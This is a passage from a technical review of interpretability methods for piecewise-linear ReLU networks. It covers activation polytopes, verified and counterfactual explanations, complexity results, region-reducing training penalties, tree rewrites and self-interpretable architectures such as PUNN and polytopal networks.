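To answer "why not the other class?", the algorithm first searches the input's own polytope for that class. If it finds the class there, it answers by comparing the two classes' linear functions. Otherwise it tries patterns that differ in one unit, then two, and so on, and returns the inequalities that separate the original polytope from the first one that contains the other class. The algorithm measures nearness by the number of units switched, not by distance. For example, at (0.8, 0.15) it would stop in the input's own polytope, although the positive input at the shortest distance is in the next one.

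The answer can also be incomplete. At (0.2, 0.4), the answer would be that x₁ is not greater than x₂. But (0.35, 0.30) satisfies x₁ > x₂ and is still positive, because the class changes only when x₁ exceeds x₂ by 1/6. Woods and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how often this would mislead anyone in practice.

The region in an explanation can extend beyond one activation polytope. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) starts with the statements that an input equals a given sample and that the network puts it in a different class from the sample. A logic solver proves that these contradict each other. Craig interpolation then extracts from the proof a formula that is true of the sample and still contradicts the second statement, so every input that satisfies the formula has the sample's class. The formula can relate several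 features, such as age and cholesterol in a model of heart attack risk, whereas older formal explanations give each feature a separate range.

These formulas are quick to compute but long. For networks with 50, 40 and 200 hidden units, the usual versions had about 51, 46 and 209 inequalities, one for each hidden unit plus one for each rival class. An activation polytope has the same number before anyone removes the redundant ones. For the heart attack network, Labbaf and colleagues shortened the formula from 51 inequalities to fewer than four on average, which a doctor could read, but this took 17 seconds per patient instead of 0.04. For the other two networks, the full shortening exceeded the limit of two hours per dataset. Another version of the technique only restated the sample, and yet another produced more than 67,000 inequalities per digit.

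Verified explanations use a simpler region, a box around the input. A robust explanation is a set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the same class even if every other feature changes by up to ε. For (0.8, 0.6) with ε = 0.15, fixing x₂ is enough, because the score then stays above 0.5. Fixing only x₁ is not enough, because lowering x₂ to 0.45 makes the score −0.05. With ε = 0.8, both features have to stay fixed, so the explanation depends on the user's choice of ε.

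De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, compute such sets by freeing one feature or group of features at a time and using a verifier to try to prove that the class cannot change. The verifier calculates bounds on the output over the whole box, and splits the problem according to whether a particular unit is on or off only if those bounds are too loose. It therefore handles many polytopes at once, so the method can run on much larger networks than listing polytopes would allow.

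Larger networks make the explanations less informative, however. For digits and a network with 20 ReLU units, the set averaged 71 of the 784 pixels and took 21 seconds. For a convolutional network with 230,000 ReLU units and a larger ε, it averaged 457 pixels, more than half of the image, and took 74 minutes. The verifier ran out of time before it could decide whether 249 of those pixels mattered, and De Palma and colleagues report these separately as "unknown".

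Even without timeouts, the set is minimal only in the sense that no single feature can be freed from it. When the researchers tested the pixels in another order, the average set size for the 20-unit network rose from 71 to 91.

| Method | Input | Output | Guarantee | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICE (Villani and colleagues) | One input | Nearest input of another class | No closer one exists | 21 hidden units |
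| Dethise and Canini | A chosen area | Its polytopes and linear functions | Covers every input in the area | Up to 896 hidden units, with two inputs varied |
| Labbaf and colleagues | One input | A formula for a region | Every input in the region has the same class | 40 to 200 hidden units |
| De Palma and colleagues | One input and a limit ε | Features to keep fixed | Changes of up to ε in the others do not alter the class | 20 to 230,000 ReLU units |
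| Woods and colleagues | One input and, for "why not", a rival class | Inequalities | Every input that satisfies the "why" inequalities has the same class | None |

### Inequalities or corners

One can describe a bounded polytope by its inequalities or by its corners. If both inputs of the small network run from 0 to 1, the "why" region for (0.8, 0.6) has corners at (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1), (1, 0.5) and (7/12, 5/12). Woods and colleagues say corners are arguably easier to interpret, because they show the smallest and largest value of each feature. In this region, x₁ runs from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from about 0.42 to 1.

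Those ranges are easy to misread because they describe a rectangle around the region, which includes inputs that the explanation does not cover. For example, the point (0.9, 0.45) is within both ranges, but its score is −0.15, so the network classifies it as negative. Inequalities avoid this mistake because they keep the relation between the features.

Inequalities become hard to read in large networks because each hidden unit adds one, with a weight for every feature. Even after the redundant inequalities are removed, an average polytope for 784-pixel images may have 1,568 sides, which would take more than 1.2 million weights to write down. Woods and colleagues suggest training networks with many zero weights, so that each inequality involves only a few features.

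With many features, a region can have too many corners to list. A box with 25 dimensions, one for each Pensieve input, has 50 sides and about 34 million corners. A box with 784 dimensions has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or roughly 10²³⁶. The number of corners can also grow with the size of the network, because more units can give a polytope more sides. Woods and colleagues conclude that the length of the corner description does not depend on network size, because they treat 2ᴰ as the maximum for any polytope with D inputs. But a pentagon has two dimensions and five corners, which exceeds their maximum of four. Corners are practical for two or three features, where one can also draw the region.

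### Which questions are hard to answer

Each of these methods becomes slow or loses part of its guarantee as networks grow. Better software can delay this, but complexity theory suggests it cannot prevent it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how hard it is to answer questions about their predictions when all input features are 0 or 1. In the table, "polynomial" means the time to answer a question grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size. The other entries mean no polynomial-time method is known or expected.

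| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of features whose change alters the class? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees the class? | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some features are fixed, how many inputs have a given class? | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

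In a linear model, one can find the smallest set of feature changes that alters the class by ranking the features by how far changing each would move the score towards the other class, then changing them in that order until the class changes. In a tree, one can compare the input with the path to every leaf of another class. A ReLU network can imitate any logic formula, so finding even one input with another class can be as hard as finding values that satisfy an arbitrary formula. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the class is probably harder still, because merely checking a proposed set requires proving that the class stays the same however the other features are filled in. This problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems believed to be harder than NP.

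None of the three models is easy on every question. Counting is hard for a linear model because it requires counting the combinations of weights whose sum stays below a limit. It is easy for a tree, where one adds up the inputs that reach each leaf, but finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard even though the tree's rules are visible. The network is never easier than either of them, and it is harder than the linear model on two of the three questions.

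A piecewise-linear network can therefore be "read directly" only in a narrow sense. Anyone with the weights can quickly compute the linear function and the inequalities that apply to a given input, but the input's distance from another class and the features that guarantee its class also depend on other polytopes. Given a complete list of polytopes, finding the smallest change that alters the class takes one convex program per polytope, but the list may be exponentially longer than the network. These are worst-case results, and PICE shows that a network with 21 hidden units is manageable. For a large network, there may be no practical way to tell an applicant what would have changed the decision, even though the local formula can be read exactly.

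## Training and simplifying networks so that the pieces are few

The more polytopes a network has, the longer it takes to find the nearest change of class or to prove something about all inputs, and the less of the list anyone can read. Gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot directly use a penalty on the number of polytopes, because it changes the weights in tiny steps and a tiny step usually leaves the number unchanged. Researchers instead penalise a smoother quantity that tends to rise and fall with the number, or they train without a penalty and simplify the network afterwards. A penalty during training only influences which network results, so the rewriting of that network is still exact, whereas simplifying afterwards usually produces a different model from the one that was trained.

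### Penalties on weights and activity

Chu and colleagues trained their networks a second time, allowing no negative weights and keeping as many weights as possible close to zero. The number of polytopes containing training data fell from 266 to 41 on the synthetic points, from 78 to 3 on boots and bags, and from 23 to 18 on coats and pullovers. Test accuracy stayed at 99.9% for boots and bags and fell from 86.8% to 86.7% for coats and pullovers. They report only one network of each kind, so the drop from 23 to 18 may be due to chance.

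They do not explain why the constraints have this effect, but one likely reason is that some first-layer units are on for every image. Pixel values are never negative, so if the weights are not negative either, the input to a first-layer unit cannot fall below the unit's bias. A unit with a positive bias is therefore always on, and its hyperplane does not divide the data.

The constraints need not reduce accuracy much, because the network has one logit per class and predicts by comparing them. Any set of weights can be written as the difference between two sets of non-negative weights, so evidence against a boot can appear as evidence for a bag. A logistic regression with a single set of non-negative weights has no second set to subtract, and it reached only 77.6% on boots and bags. The two classes' weights should therefore be read together, even though each set looks like a tidy picture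 of its class (the collar and breast of a coat, for example). Brightening a pixel never lowers either logit, so its effect on the prediction depends on which logit rises more.

Nearly all the training images ended up in a single polytope: 7,988 of the 8,000 boots and bags, and 7,874 (98.4%) of the coats and pullovers. Chu and colleagues compare this to "divide and conquer". They suggest that separating out a few difficult images lets one linear classifier separate the rest better.

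On coats and pullovers, the network's main local classifier is right for 89.4% of the 7,874 images it handles, or about 7,040. Even if it were wrong about the remaining 126, it would be right for 88.0% of all 8,000. The paper's logistic regression, which is also a single linear classifier, was right for only 84.7% of the same images. The network's advantage therefore seems to owe little to its 17 other polytopes, and the logistic regression was probably not fitted as well as it could have been.

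A penalty on the outputs of the hidden units can also reduce the number of pieces. Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, tried one on 100,000 artificial examples with ten true-or-false features. The answer was "true" if v₁ and v₃ were both true, or if v₂ was true and v₃ false, and the other seven features were noise. Their network, with layers of four and two units, learned the rule perfectly and used three activation patterns. One pattern, with every unit off, contained all the examples whose answer was "false". The other two each matched one half of the rule, with a weight of zero on v₂ in the pattern for "v₁ and v₃" and on v₁ in the other.

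Without the penalty, the network also solved the task but used eight patterns, one for each combination of the three relevant features. Both lists are exact, but the rule is much easier to see in the shorter one.

They then trained the same kind of network to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The network was 77% accurate, and they again found three patterns. One contained only third-class men, for whom the network always predicted death, and another only first-class women, for whom it always predicted survival. The other 80% of passengers shared the third. Even with so few pieces, the weights may not make sense. For example, the data code the titles Mr, Miss, Mrs, Master and "rare" as the numbers 1 to 5, so it is hard to say what a weight on "title" means.

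Picchiotti and Gori acknowledge that a network may still produce many patterns. They suggest minimising the entropy of the partition, which is low when most examples share a few patterns, but they leave this for later work.

Penalties that favour simplicity can also work against rules that people find easy to read. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies Radon total variation in networks with one very wide hidden layer. For a finite network with one hidden layer, this measure is the sum of how much the weights change at each unit's hyperplane. In the small network, the change is 2√2 at the boundary of h₁ and 3√2 at the boundary of h₂, about 7.1 in total. A low total limits how complicated the decision boundary can be.

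A rule such as "under 25 and earning less than 20,000" picks out a box in the input space. Kumar proves that the function that is 1 inside such boxes and 0 outside has infinite Radon total variation. With more than one input, this remains true even if a piecewise-linear ramp replaces each sharp edge. A network trained to keep this measure low may therefore approximate such a rule poorly, even if the network's boundary is simple.

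### Larger regions around each input

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, try to enlarge the polytope around each training example. They define an example's margin as the distance to the nearest face of its polytope, which is

min |z| / ‖∇z‖,

where z is a hidden unit's input, ∇z is its gradient with respect to the network's input, and the minimum is over all hidden units. At (0.8, 0.6) in the small network, it is the 0.141 found earlier.

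One could simply reward large margins during training, but then only the nearest unit would matter for each example, and the ratio is awkward to optimise. Lee and colleagues replace it with a penalty that resembles the one in support vector machines, an older kind of linear classifier. For each unit, they add

‖∇z‖² + C max(0, 1 − |z|)

and average over the units, with C controlling the balance between the two terms. The first term favours small gradients and the second favours inputs that are well away from the point where the unit switches. Neither would be enough alone. Halving all of a unit's weights and its bias, for example, halves its gradient but does not move its boundary.

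They tested this on a fully connected network for handwritten digits.

| Training | Accuracy | Linear regions among 10,000 test images | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 |
| With the penalty, C = 0.25 | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 |
| With the penalty, C = 1 | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0297 |

The median margin grew about fifteenfold with no loss of accuracy, and about fiftyfold with a loss of one percentage point. But the list of regions hardly got shorter. Even in the last row, there are 85 regions for every 100 images, and some regions contain different digits that look alike, such as 1 and 7.

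The margins are also small in absolute terms. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for these images, one grey level is about 0.004. In the ordinary network, at least three quarters of the images have a margin smaller than that, so for those images the guarantee does not cover even the smallest possible change to one pixel. In the last row, the median margin allows a change of seven grey levels in one pixel, or about a quarter of a grey level in all 784 at once. The larger margin makes the gradient a steadier explanation of one prediction, as Lee and colleagues intended, but it doesn't help anyone read the whole network.

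The benefit was much smaller on photographs. Lee and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on 256 classes of objects, estimating the penalty from a random sample of the input dimensions because computing it in full would take too much memory. With the penalty, accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 80.7% without it, and the typical change in the gradient near an image fell by only about 6%. They could not compute the margins because each image had about 270,000 input dimensions.

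### Forcing one formula on a chosen region

Sometimes a reader needs a single formula for only part of the input space. Balestriero and LeCun's 2023 POLICE algorithm guarantees this for one convex region described by its corners. It relies on the fact that if a linear function is positive at every corner of such a region, it is positive throughout. POLICE adjusts the network's biases layer by layer until each unit has the same state at every corner, so the whole region lies inside one polytope.

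Suppose we want the small network to apply one formula for all x₁ from 0.6 to 0.9 and x₂ from 0.5 to 0.7. The unit h₁ is on at all four corners. The input to h₂ is x₁ − x₂, which is positive at three corners but −0.1 at (0.6, 0.7). Adding 0.1 to the bias of h₂ raises that value to zero, where on and off give the same output. The score is now −x₁ + 5x₂ − 1.8 on the whole rectangle, but at (0.8, 0.6) it has dropped from 0.7 to 0.4. POLICE makes its adjustments during training so that the other weights can adapt to such changes.

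If two regions have the same activation pattern, they lie in the same polytope. Polytopes are convex, so the network must use the same formula for everything between them too. *mPOLICE* (Ataei, Cheong and Butscher, 2025) avoids this by giving each region its own pattern. It chooses each unit's state by a majority vote of the region's corners, and flips a few units if two regions end up with identical patterns. It then looks for the smallest change to the weights and biases that produces these states. Changing the biases alone may not work. For example, a unit that computes wx + b with w > 0 cannot be on for x from 0 to 1 and off for x from 2 to 3, whatever b is.

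One of their tests fits a network to a sine wave while requiring a constant value on one interval and a value of at most −0.5 on another. Enforcement reduced the violation from 0.026 to 0.0008. Some violation remains because enforcement guarantees only the single formula, while a penalty pushes that formula towards the required values. The mean squared error on the rest of the wave rose from 0.0044 to 0.0072, and enforcement took 23% of the total training time.

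Ataei and colleagues describe only experiments with one or two inputs. Using more inputs would be difficult because the method needs the region's corners, which soon become too many to list. Within that limit, a user can choose in advance where the explanation has to be simple, but the number of pieces elsewhere stays as large as before.

### Merging polytopes and refitting

Sudjianto and colleagues simplify the network after training it. They represent each polytope by the average of its training examples and link it to its nearest neighbours. A clustering algorithm then joins linked polytopes with similar weights and intercepts until a chosen number of groups remains (they try 1 to 20). They merge any group with too few examples, for example fewer than 30, into the nearest large group. Finally, they fit a new linear or logistic regression to the data in each group.

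An optional further step, called flattening, builds a new network with a single hidden layer and one unit per group. Each unit starts with the weights of one group's regression, and training then continues.

The table shows the results on test data. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The first four rows are averages over 100 runs.

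| Data | Measure | Original network | Merged | Flattened | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy wave | Squared error (lower is better) | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 0.0839 | 10.3 |
| Two noisy circles | AUC | 0.9174 | 0.8720 | 0.8845 | 9.4 |
| Boston house prices | Squared error (lower is better) | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 0.0087 | 4.0 |
| FICO credit data | AUC | 0.8002 | 0.8050 | 0.7962 | 1.6 |
| Home loans | AUC | 0.8316 | 0.8388 | 0.8368 | 3 |

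On the home loans, three regressions replace 62 local classifiers and predict slightly better. Sudjianto and colleagues interpret the three groups as borrowers of middling, low and high credit quality. In the first group, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value matter most. In the second, the most important factor is whether the borrower is already behind on payments, and in the third, it is whether the loan dates from before or after the financial crisis. The third regression fits 55 features to 219 loans, of which only 32 (14.6%) defaulted. Its AUC on those same loans is 0.987, which probably reflects some overfitting.

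The merged model is newly fitted to the data, so its predictions differ from the network's and it no longer describes the network exactly. If a bank keeps the original network in use, the merged model is only a surrogate for it. If the bank uses the merged model instead, the three regressions describe how it scores loans, but not how it selects the regression for each application. To select one, the model runs the old network, finds the activation pattern and looks up the group. A group of polytopes need not be convex, so there may be no short list of inequalities that describes it. The regressions can also give different scores where two groups meet, so a tiny change in an application can make the score jump, which cannot happen in the original network.

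Flattening solves these problems. The flattened network for the home loans has three hidden units and therefore at most eight polytopes, and anyone can write out a short, exact description of it. Its AUC of 0.8368 is also higher than the original network's. However, readers cannot draw certain conclusions about the original network from this description.

The single logistic regression that replaced the FICO network came from one run, but over 100 runs the algorithm usually found only one or two groups. There were already signs in the local classifiers that one formula would be enough. Of the ten local classifiers with the most applicants, six ranked the whole dataset better than they ranked the applicants in their own polytope, and their weights were similar. The network had apparently learned much the same linear formula many times. In the circles network, by contrast, the most populated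 local classifier had an AUC of 0.74 in its own polytope but 0.50, no better than guessing, on the whole dataset.

The FICO result supports Rudin's premise about simple models and structured data, but it is weaker support for rewriting networks, because fitting a logistic regression at the start would have shown the same thing with less work. Merging is more useful when the data need a few linear pieces, as with the home loans, since the network can then help identify where to divide the data. On the circles, merging lowered AUC by 0.045 because a round boundary needs many straight pieces.

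### Networks as decision trees

A list of polytopes has no order, so it is hard to find the entry for a given input. A decision tree instead applies one test at a time. Ordinary trees test single features, such as whether income is above 30,000, while oblique trees test whether a weighted sum of features is above some value.

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, showed that a network can be represented exactly as a tree, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof for feedforward ReLU networks. Each hidden unit becomes a test, and each complete set of results leads to a local linear classifier. For the small network, the tree first tests whether x₁ + x₂ > 1 and then, on both branches, whether x₁ > x₂. The four leaves are the four rows of the earlier table. In a deeper network, the tests for a later layer depend on the earlier results, because the multiplied-out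 weights depend on them.

This does not shorten the description. With N hidden units, the full tree has N tests on every path and 2ᴺ leaves. Removing the branches that no input can reach still leaves one leaf per polytope. Each test may also involve every feature. Single-feature tests would be easier to read, but Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Neural Trees*, warn that they can lead to an unmanageable number of rules, because a network's boundaries are usually not parallel to the axes. A tree with single-feature tests has to approximate a slanted boundary with axis-parallel steps.

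*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses the equivalence in the other direction, to train trees. Oblique trees are hard to train directly because the number of possible splits is enormous and each split gives an all-or-nothing answer, which provides no useful gradient for gradient descent. Lee and Jaakkola instead train a ReLU network and base its predictions on the gradients of its hidden units. These gradients are constant within each polytope, so the prediction is too, as in a leaf of a tree. Training starts with a smooth version of ReLU and gradually replaces it with ReLU itself.

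With one unit per layer, M units give a tree of depth M with 2ᴹ − 1 questions, so 12 units can represent 4,095 questions. The questions are closely related. In one example, the first question is whether x₁ − x₂ + 1 ≥ 0. If not, the second is whether −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 ≥ 0; if so, it is whether −3x₂ + 8 ≥ 0. The weights of the two possible second questions, (−4, 1) and (0, −3), differ by four times the weights of the first, (1, −1). This dependence between questions limits what the tree can express but makes overfitting less likely.

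The trees were tested on predicting molecular properties. On a dataset of 41,127 compounds and their activity against HIV, the tree had an AUC of 0.728. The best competing single-tree method reached 0.636, and a random forest, which averages hundreds of trees, reached 0.796.

The tree uses far fewer leaves than it could. On a smaller dataset of 1,513 molecules, the training data reached only 86 of the 4,096 possible leaves in a tree of depth 12. Only 7.9% of the test molecules fell in leaves that no training molecule had reached, and the tree ranked those no worse than the rest. In the FICO network, nearly nine in ten new applicants would probably fall in pieces that no training applicant had reached.

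The tree is still hard to read because each question can have weights for up to 2,048 chemical substructures. Lee and Jaakkola's drawing of a 16-leaf tree shows only the largest weights at each question, so it only approximates the exact tree.

Other ways of getting a smaller tree are also inexact. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) builds trees from the activation patterns of each layer and finds that ignoring patterns shared by few examples makes the trees much smaller. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), Frosst and Hinton train a tree to imitate the network's outputs, not its computation, and then use the tree to make the predictions. As with the merged model, the tree can accurately explain its own predictions without explaining the network's.

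One can instead fix the size of the tree before training. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) describes a network that encodes a tree. For each question in the tree, the network has one unit in its first layer and two in its second, for the answers "true" and "false". It has one output for each leaf. The largest output is always the one for the leaf that the input would reach in the tree, so the trained network converts back into a tree without error. A tree with four questions has five leaves before and after training.

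## Architectures designed to show their regions or weights

A network that encodes a tree is readable because its designer decided before training what each unit would stand for. Other designs make other parts of the computation readable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) sorts such networks by the form of their explanations, which can be attributions, functions, concepts, prototypes or rules. A comparison with exact rewriting depends more on which object the reader can see. This may be the region of input space that belongs to a class, the position of an input inside a hidden layer, or the weights that the network applied to one input. Few of these networks have decision regions that anyone could write down as a short list of linear inequalities, although the literature on them often uses the terms polytope, region and linear model.

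### Classes enclosed by a few half-spaces

If training adjusts the sides of a decision region directly, nobody has to extract the region afterwards. Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues (2014), in *Large-Margin Convex Polytope Machine*, train a two-class classifier that encloses one class in a convex polytope. The classifier assigns an input to the enclosed class if the input satisfies all of the polytope's inequalities, and to the other class otherwise.

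The small network's negative class happens to have this form. It is the set of inputs with x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1/6 and −x₁ + 5x₂ ≤ 1.5, so a polytope with two sides gives the same predictions as the four-row table. However, the two-sided version gives different scores. It scores an input by the larger of −3x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.5 and −x₁ + 5x₂ − 1.5, which is 1.1 at (0.2, 0.4), where the network's score is 0.5. This kind of classifier is therefore a single maxout unit, which is itself a piecewise-linear network.

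Such a model is easier to read than to train, because training must decide which side should exclude each example outside the polytope, and a poor early choice can be hard to undo. In *Large-Margin Convex Polytope Machine*, Kantchelian and colleagues use gradient descent with a heuristic for avoiding bad solutions. On handwritten digits, text topics and web security data, they report results comparable to or better than those of kernel support vector machines, a standard non-linear method, with training that was sometimes several orders of magnitude faster. Extra sides did not seem to cause overfitting, so a designer concerned only with accuracy has no reason to keep the number of sides small enough to read.

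In theory, the number of sides can stay fairly small. If some polytope with t sides separates the data with a margin, the algorithm in *Learning convex polytopes with margin* (2018) finds a separating polytope with about t log t sides, in time polynomial in t.

*MAGIC* (2020), a method for finding subtypes of brain diseases, places the control subjects inside a polytope and requires each patient to lie beyond at least one of its sides. It alternates between assigning patients to sides and refitting the sides. Patients assigned to the same side form a subtype, and the weights of that side describe how they differ from the controls.

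All this depends on one class being roughly convex. A single polytope cannot separate two interleaved half-moons, a common test problem, because any convex region that contains one moon also contains part of the other.

### Partition of Unity Neural Networks

Aldroubi (2026), in *Partition of Unity Neural Networks for Interpretable Classification with Explicit Class Regions*, allows regions of any shape. His network, PUNN for short, has a function hᵢ for each class that should be close to 1 in the region of that class and close to 0 elsewhere. At every input the functions sum to 1, which is what mathematicians mean by a partition of unity, and the network uses their values as class probabilities. It builds them from gates q₁, q₂ and so on, each with a value between 0 and 1. With C classes there are C − 1 gates:

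h₁ = q₁

hᵢ = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qᵢ₋₁) qᵢ for the classes in between

h_C = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_{C−1})

Each gate takes a share of the probability that the earlier gates have left, and the last class gets the remainder. The class probabilities therefore sum to 1 without a softmax. A gate is usually a small ReLU network θᵢ followed by the logistic function.

Aldroubi shows the gate values for a handwritten 7 that the network classified correctly but with low confidence. The gates for the digits 0, 1, 4, 5 and 6 were zero, and the others had the following values.

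| Digit | Gate value | Probability left by earlier gates | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The gate for 3 has a higher value than the gate for 2, but 3 is less probable because it comes later in the order. In another example, the network misclassified a 5 as a 6 with 97% confidence, and the trace shows that the gate for 5 had a value of only 0.023.

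These traces contain no more information than the class probabilities and the order of the classes. Dividing each probability by the sum of itself and all later ones gives the gates. In the example, 0.26/(0.26 + 0.43) gives the 0.37 of gate 3, up to rounding. Aldroubi uses this calculation to prove that PUNNs can approximate any continuous classifier, but it would also produce a trace for an ordinary softmax network. A PUNN computes its gates before its probabilities, so the trace is part of the computation. But each gate in the digit classifier is a network with two hidden layers and 784 inputs, and its value doesn't show which pixels produced it.

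The order of the classes is also arbitrary. Aldroubi trained the digit classifier with ten different orders, and average accuracy ranged from 97.26% to 97.60%, about as much as it varies between training runs. Equally accurate networks can therefore give different traces for the same image.

The class regions in the title are explicit as functions, but in general they are not polytopes. With two classes, the boundary lies where the only gate equals one half, which for a logistic gate means θ₁ = 0. If θ₁ is a ReLU network, the regions are unions of polytopes, and there may be as many of them as in any other ReLU network. With more classes, the first two tie where q₁ = (1 − q₁)q₂, or

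θ₁ = −ln(1 + e^(−θ₂)).

This boundary is curved even where θ₁ and θ₂ are both linear.

Curved regions can be an advantage. If the designer replaces θ with a geometric formula such as s(r − ‖x − c‖), the gate covers a disc whose centre c and radius r can be read directly from the formula. On two concentric circles, a PUNN with four parameters reached 98.9%, compared with 98.6% for an ordinary network with 1,218. On a similar problem, the ReLU network of Sudjianto and colleagues used 530 polytopes. On the half-moons, a more flexible shape with 24 parameters reached 98.6% and the ordinary network 100%. Aldroubi recommends such shapes mainly for data with few features, because describing a general shape takes many more numbers as the dimension rises.

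The design also works on harder images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a PUNN reached 70.65% accuracy, slightly below the 71.76% of a softmax network of similar size. The PUNN used 20 functions per class, since a class may occupy several separate regions. The full trace of one photograph is therefore a list of 1,999 gate values, which does little to explain the classification.

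### Polytopes in the hidden space

Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The Polytopal Neural Network*, put the polytope inside the network. After a chosen layer, the network replaces the layer's output z with the nearest point of a polytope that has K corners. The corners, called archetypes, are learned extremes in contrast to typical cases, and each is a weighted average of encoded training data. If a₁ to a_K are the archetypes, the next layer receives

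r = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + s_K a_K,

where no weight sₖ is negative and the weights sum to 1. This restriction on the weights is the simplex constraint. A network with three archetypes, trained to compress and reconstruct pictures of clothing, learned one each for upper-body clothing, lower-body clothing and footwear, judging by the training images with the largest weights.

Finding the nearest point is a piecewise-affine operation. Take two archetypes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that the polytope is the segment between them. The first weight is then

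s₁ = (1 + z₁ − z₂)/2,

set to 0 if the formula gives less than 0 and to 1 if it gives more than 1. For z = (0.8, 0.6), the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the next layer receives (0.6, 0.4). The formula has three linear pieces, one for each combination of archetypes with non-zero weight: the first alone, the second alone, or both. Wedenborg and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of linearly independent archetypes. With K archetypes there are at most 2ᴷ − 1 such combinations, or 1,023 for ten.

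A ReLU network with exact projections would therefore still be piecewise linear, and one could rewrite it. The networks in the experiments are not piecewise linear, because they use normalisation layers and a small auxiliary network with a softmax to estimate the weights quickly. An iterative procedure then corrects the estimates in the smaller image networks, but not in the ImageNet networks.

The polytope is also not a decision region, because inputs of every class are mapped into it. Its corners define where a hidden representation can lie, not which class it belongs to. In the ImageNet version, a linear classifier after the polytope divides it into one convex part per class. But the layers before the polytope are nonlinear, so the images mapped to one part need not form a convex set or any kind of polytope.

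In that version, one can read only the last step exactly. Each archetype has a fixed score for each class, and an image's logit for a class is the average of the archetypes' scores for that class, weighted by the image's share of each archetype, plus an intercept. The shares come from small areas of the image, so one can also see where each archetype occurs. In a photograph of a hognose snake, most areas fell near an archetype whose training images show small snakes in a scene, while those on the head fell near one that shows the species' scale pattern.

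| Data and network | Archetypes | Accuracy without the constraint | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, ConvNeXt | 128 | 81.2% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet-100, ConvNeXt | 25 | 94.6% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10, last layer of a frozen transformer | 10 | 94.47% | 94.46% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 3 | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 25 | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| Tissue images (PathMNIST) | 25 | 90.4% | 89.1% |
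| Small digit images, fully connected network | 25 | 93.5% | 86.7% |

On ImageNet-1k, constraining the representation to a polytope lowers accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, and doubling the number of archetypes recovers only 0.3. Wedenborg and colleagues also passed the features through an ordinary linear layer with 128 outputs, which lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the loss seems to come from the constraint and not from using fewer numbers. The frozen transformer loses no accuracy, but there the constraint affects only a finished summary of the image and leaves the rest of the network as unreadable as before. The result on small digit images is hard to reconcile with the claim of minimal degradation.

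To test whether the classifier depends on the archetypes, Wedenborg and colleagues removed the one with the largest weight from each representation and rescaled the other weights to sum to 1. In the small convolutional networks, this changed more predictions than removing a random archetype. The result confirms that later layers use the weights, but it is weak evidence that the archetypes are meaningful units, because removing the largest part of any weighted average usually changes the average more than removing a random part, which may have a weight close to zero. Wedenborg and colleagues acknowledge that where non-linear layers follow, as they do after the first polytope in these networks, the weights describe only the representation, and their effect on the output needs separate study.

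### Weights computed from the input

An input-dependent linear model, the form in which Golden writes a transformer, computes new weights for every input:

f(x) = w(x)·x + b(x).

Writing a score in this form does not by itself explain it, because any function can be written this way. For any score f and any non-zero input x, the weights w(x) = f(x)x/‖x‖² with b(x) = 0 reproduce the score exactly, yet they are only a rescaled copy of the input. The weights are also not slopes, as in Golden's maps. With a single input and w(x) = x, the output is x², so at x = 2 the weight is 2 but the slope is 4. A designer who uses this form has to add something that makes the weights informative.

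Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, add a penalty during training. Their model is

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x),

where the hᵢ are input features or learned concepts and a network computes the weights θᵢ. The penalty compares the gradient of f with the gradient it would have if the weights were constant. In the example of x², the two are 4 and 2 at x = 2, so training would push the weight to change more slowly. If the penalty reached zero, the weights would act as slopes near each input, as they do in a ReLU network.

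Convolutional dynamic alignment networks, or CoDA networks, are trained so that their weights align with their inputs. Each unit computes w(x)·x, where the weight vector w(x) depends on the input and has a bounded norm. The output can be large only if the weights point in nearly the same direction as the input, so training a unit to respond strongly also makes its weights resemble what it responds to. A stack of such layers also has the form W(x)x, where W(x) is the product of the layers' matrices. *Optimising for Interpretability* (2021) explains that maximising the last layer's output also maximises the outputs of the units below, so training encourages alignment in every layer. *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021) reports accuracy on a par with standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

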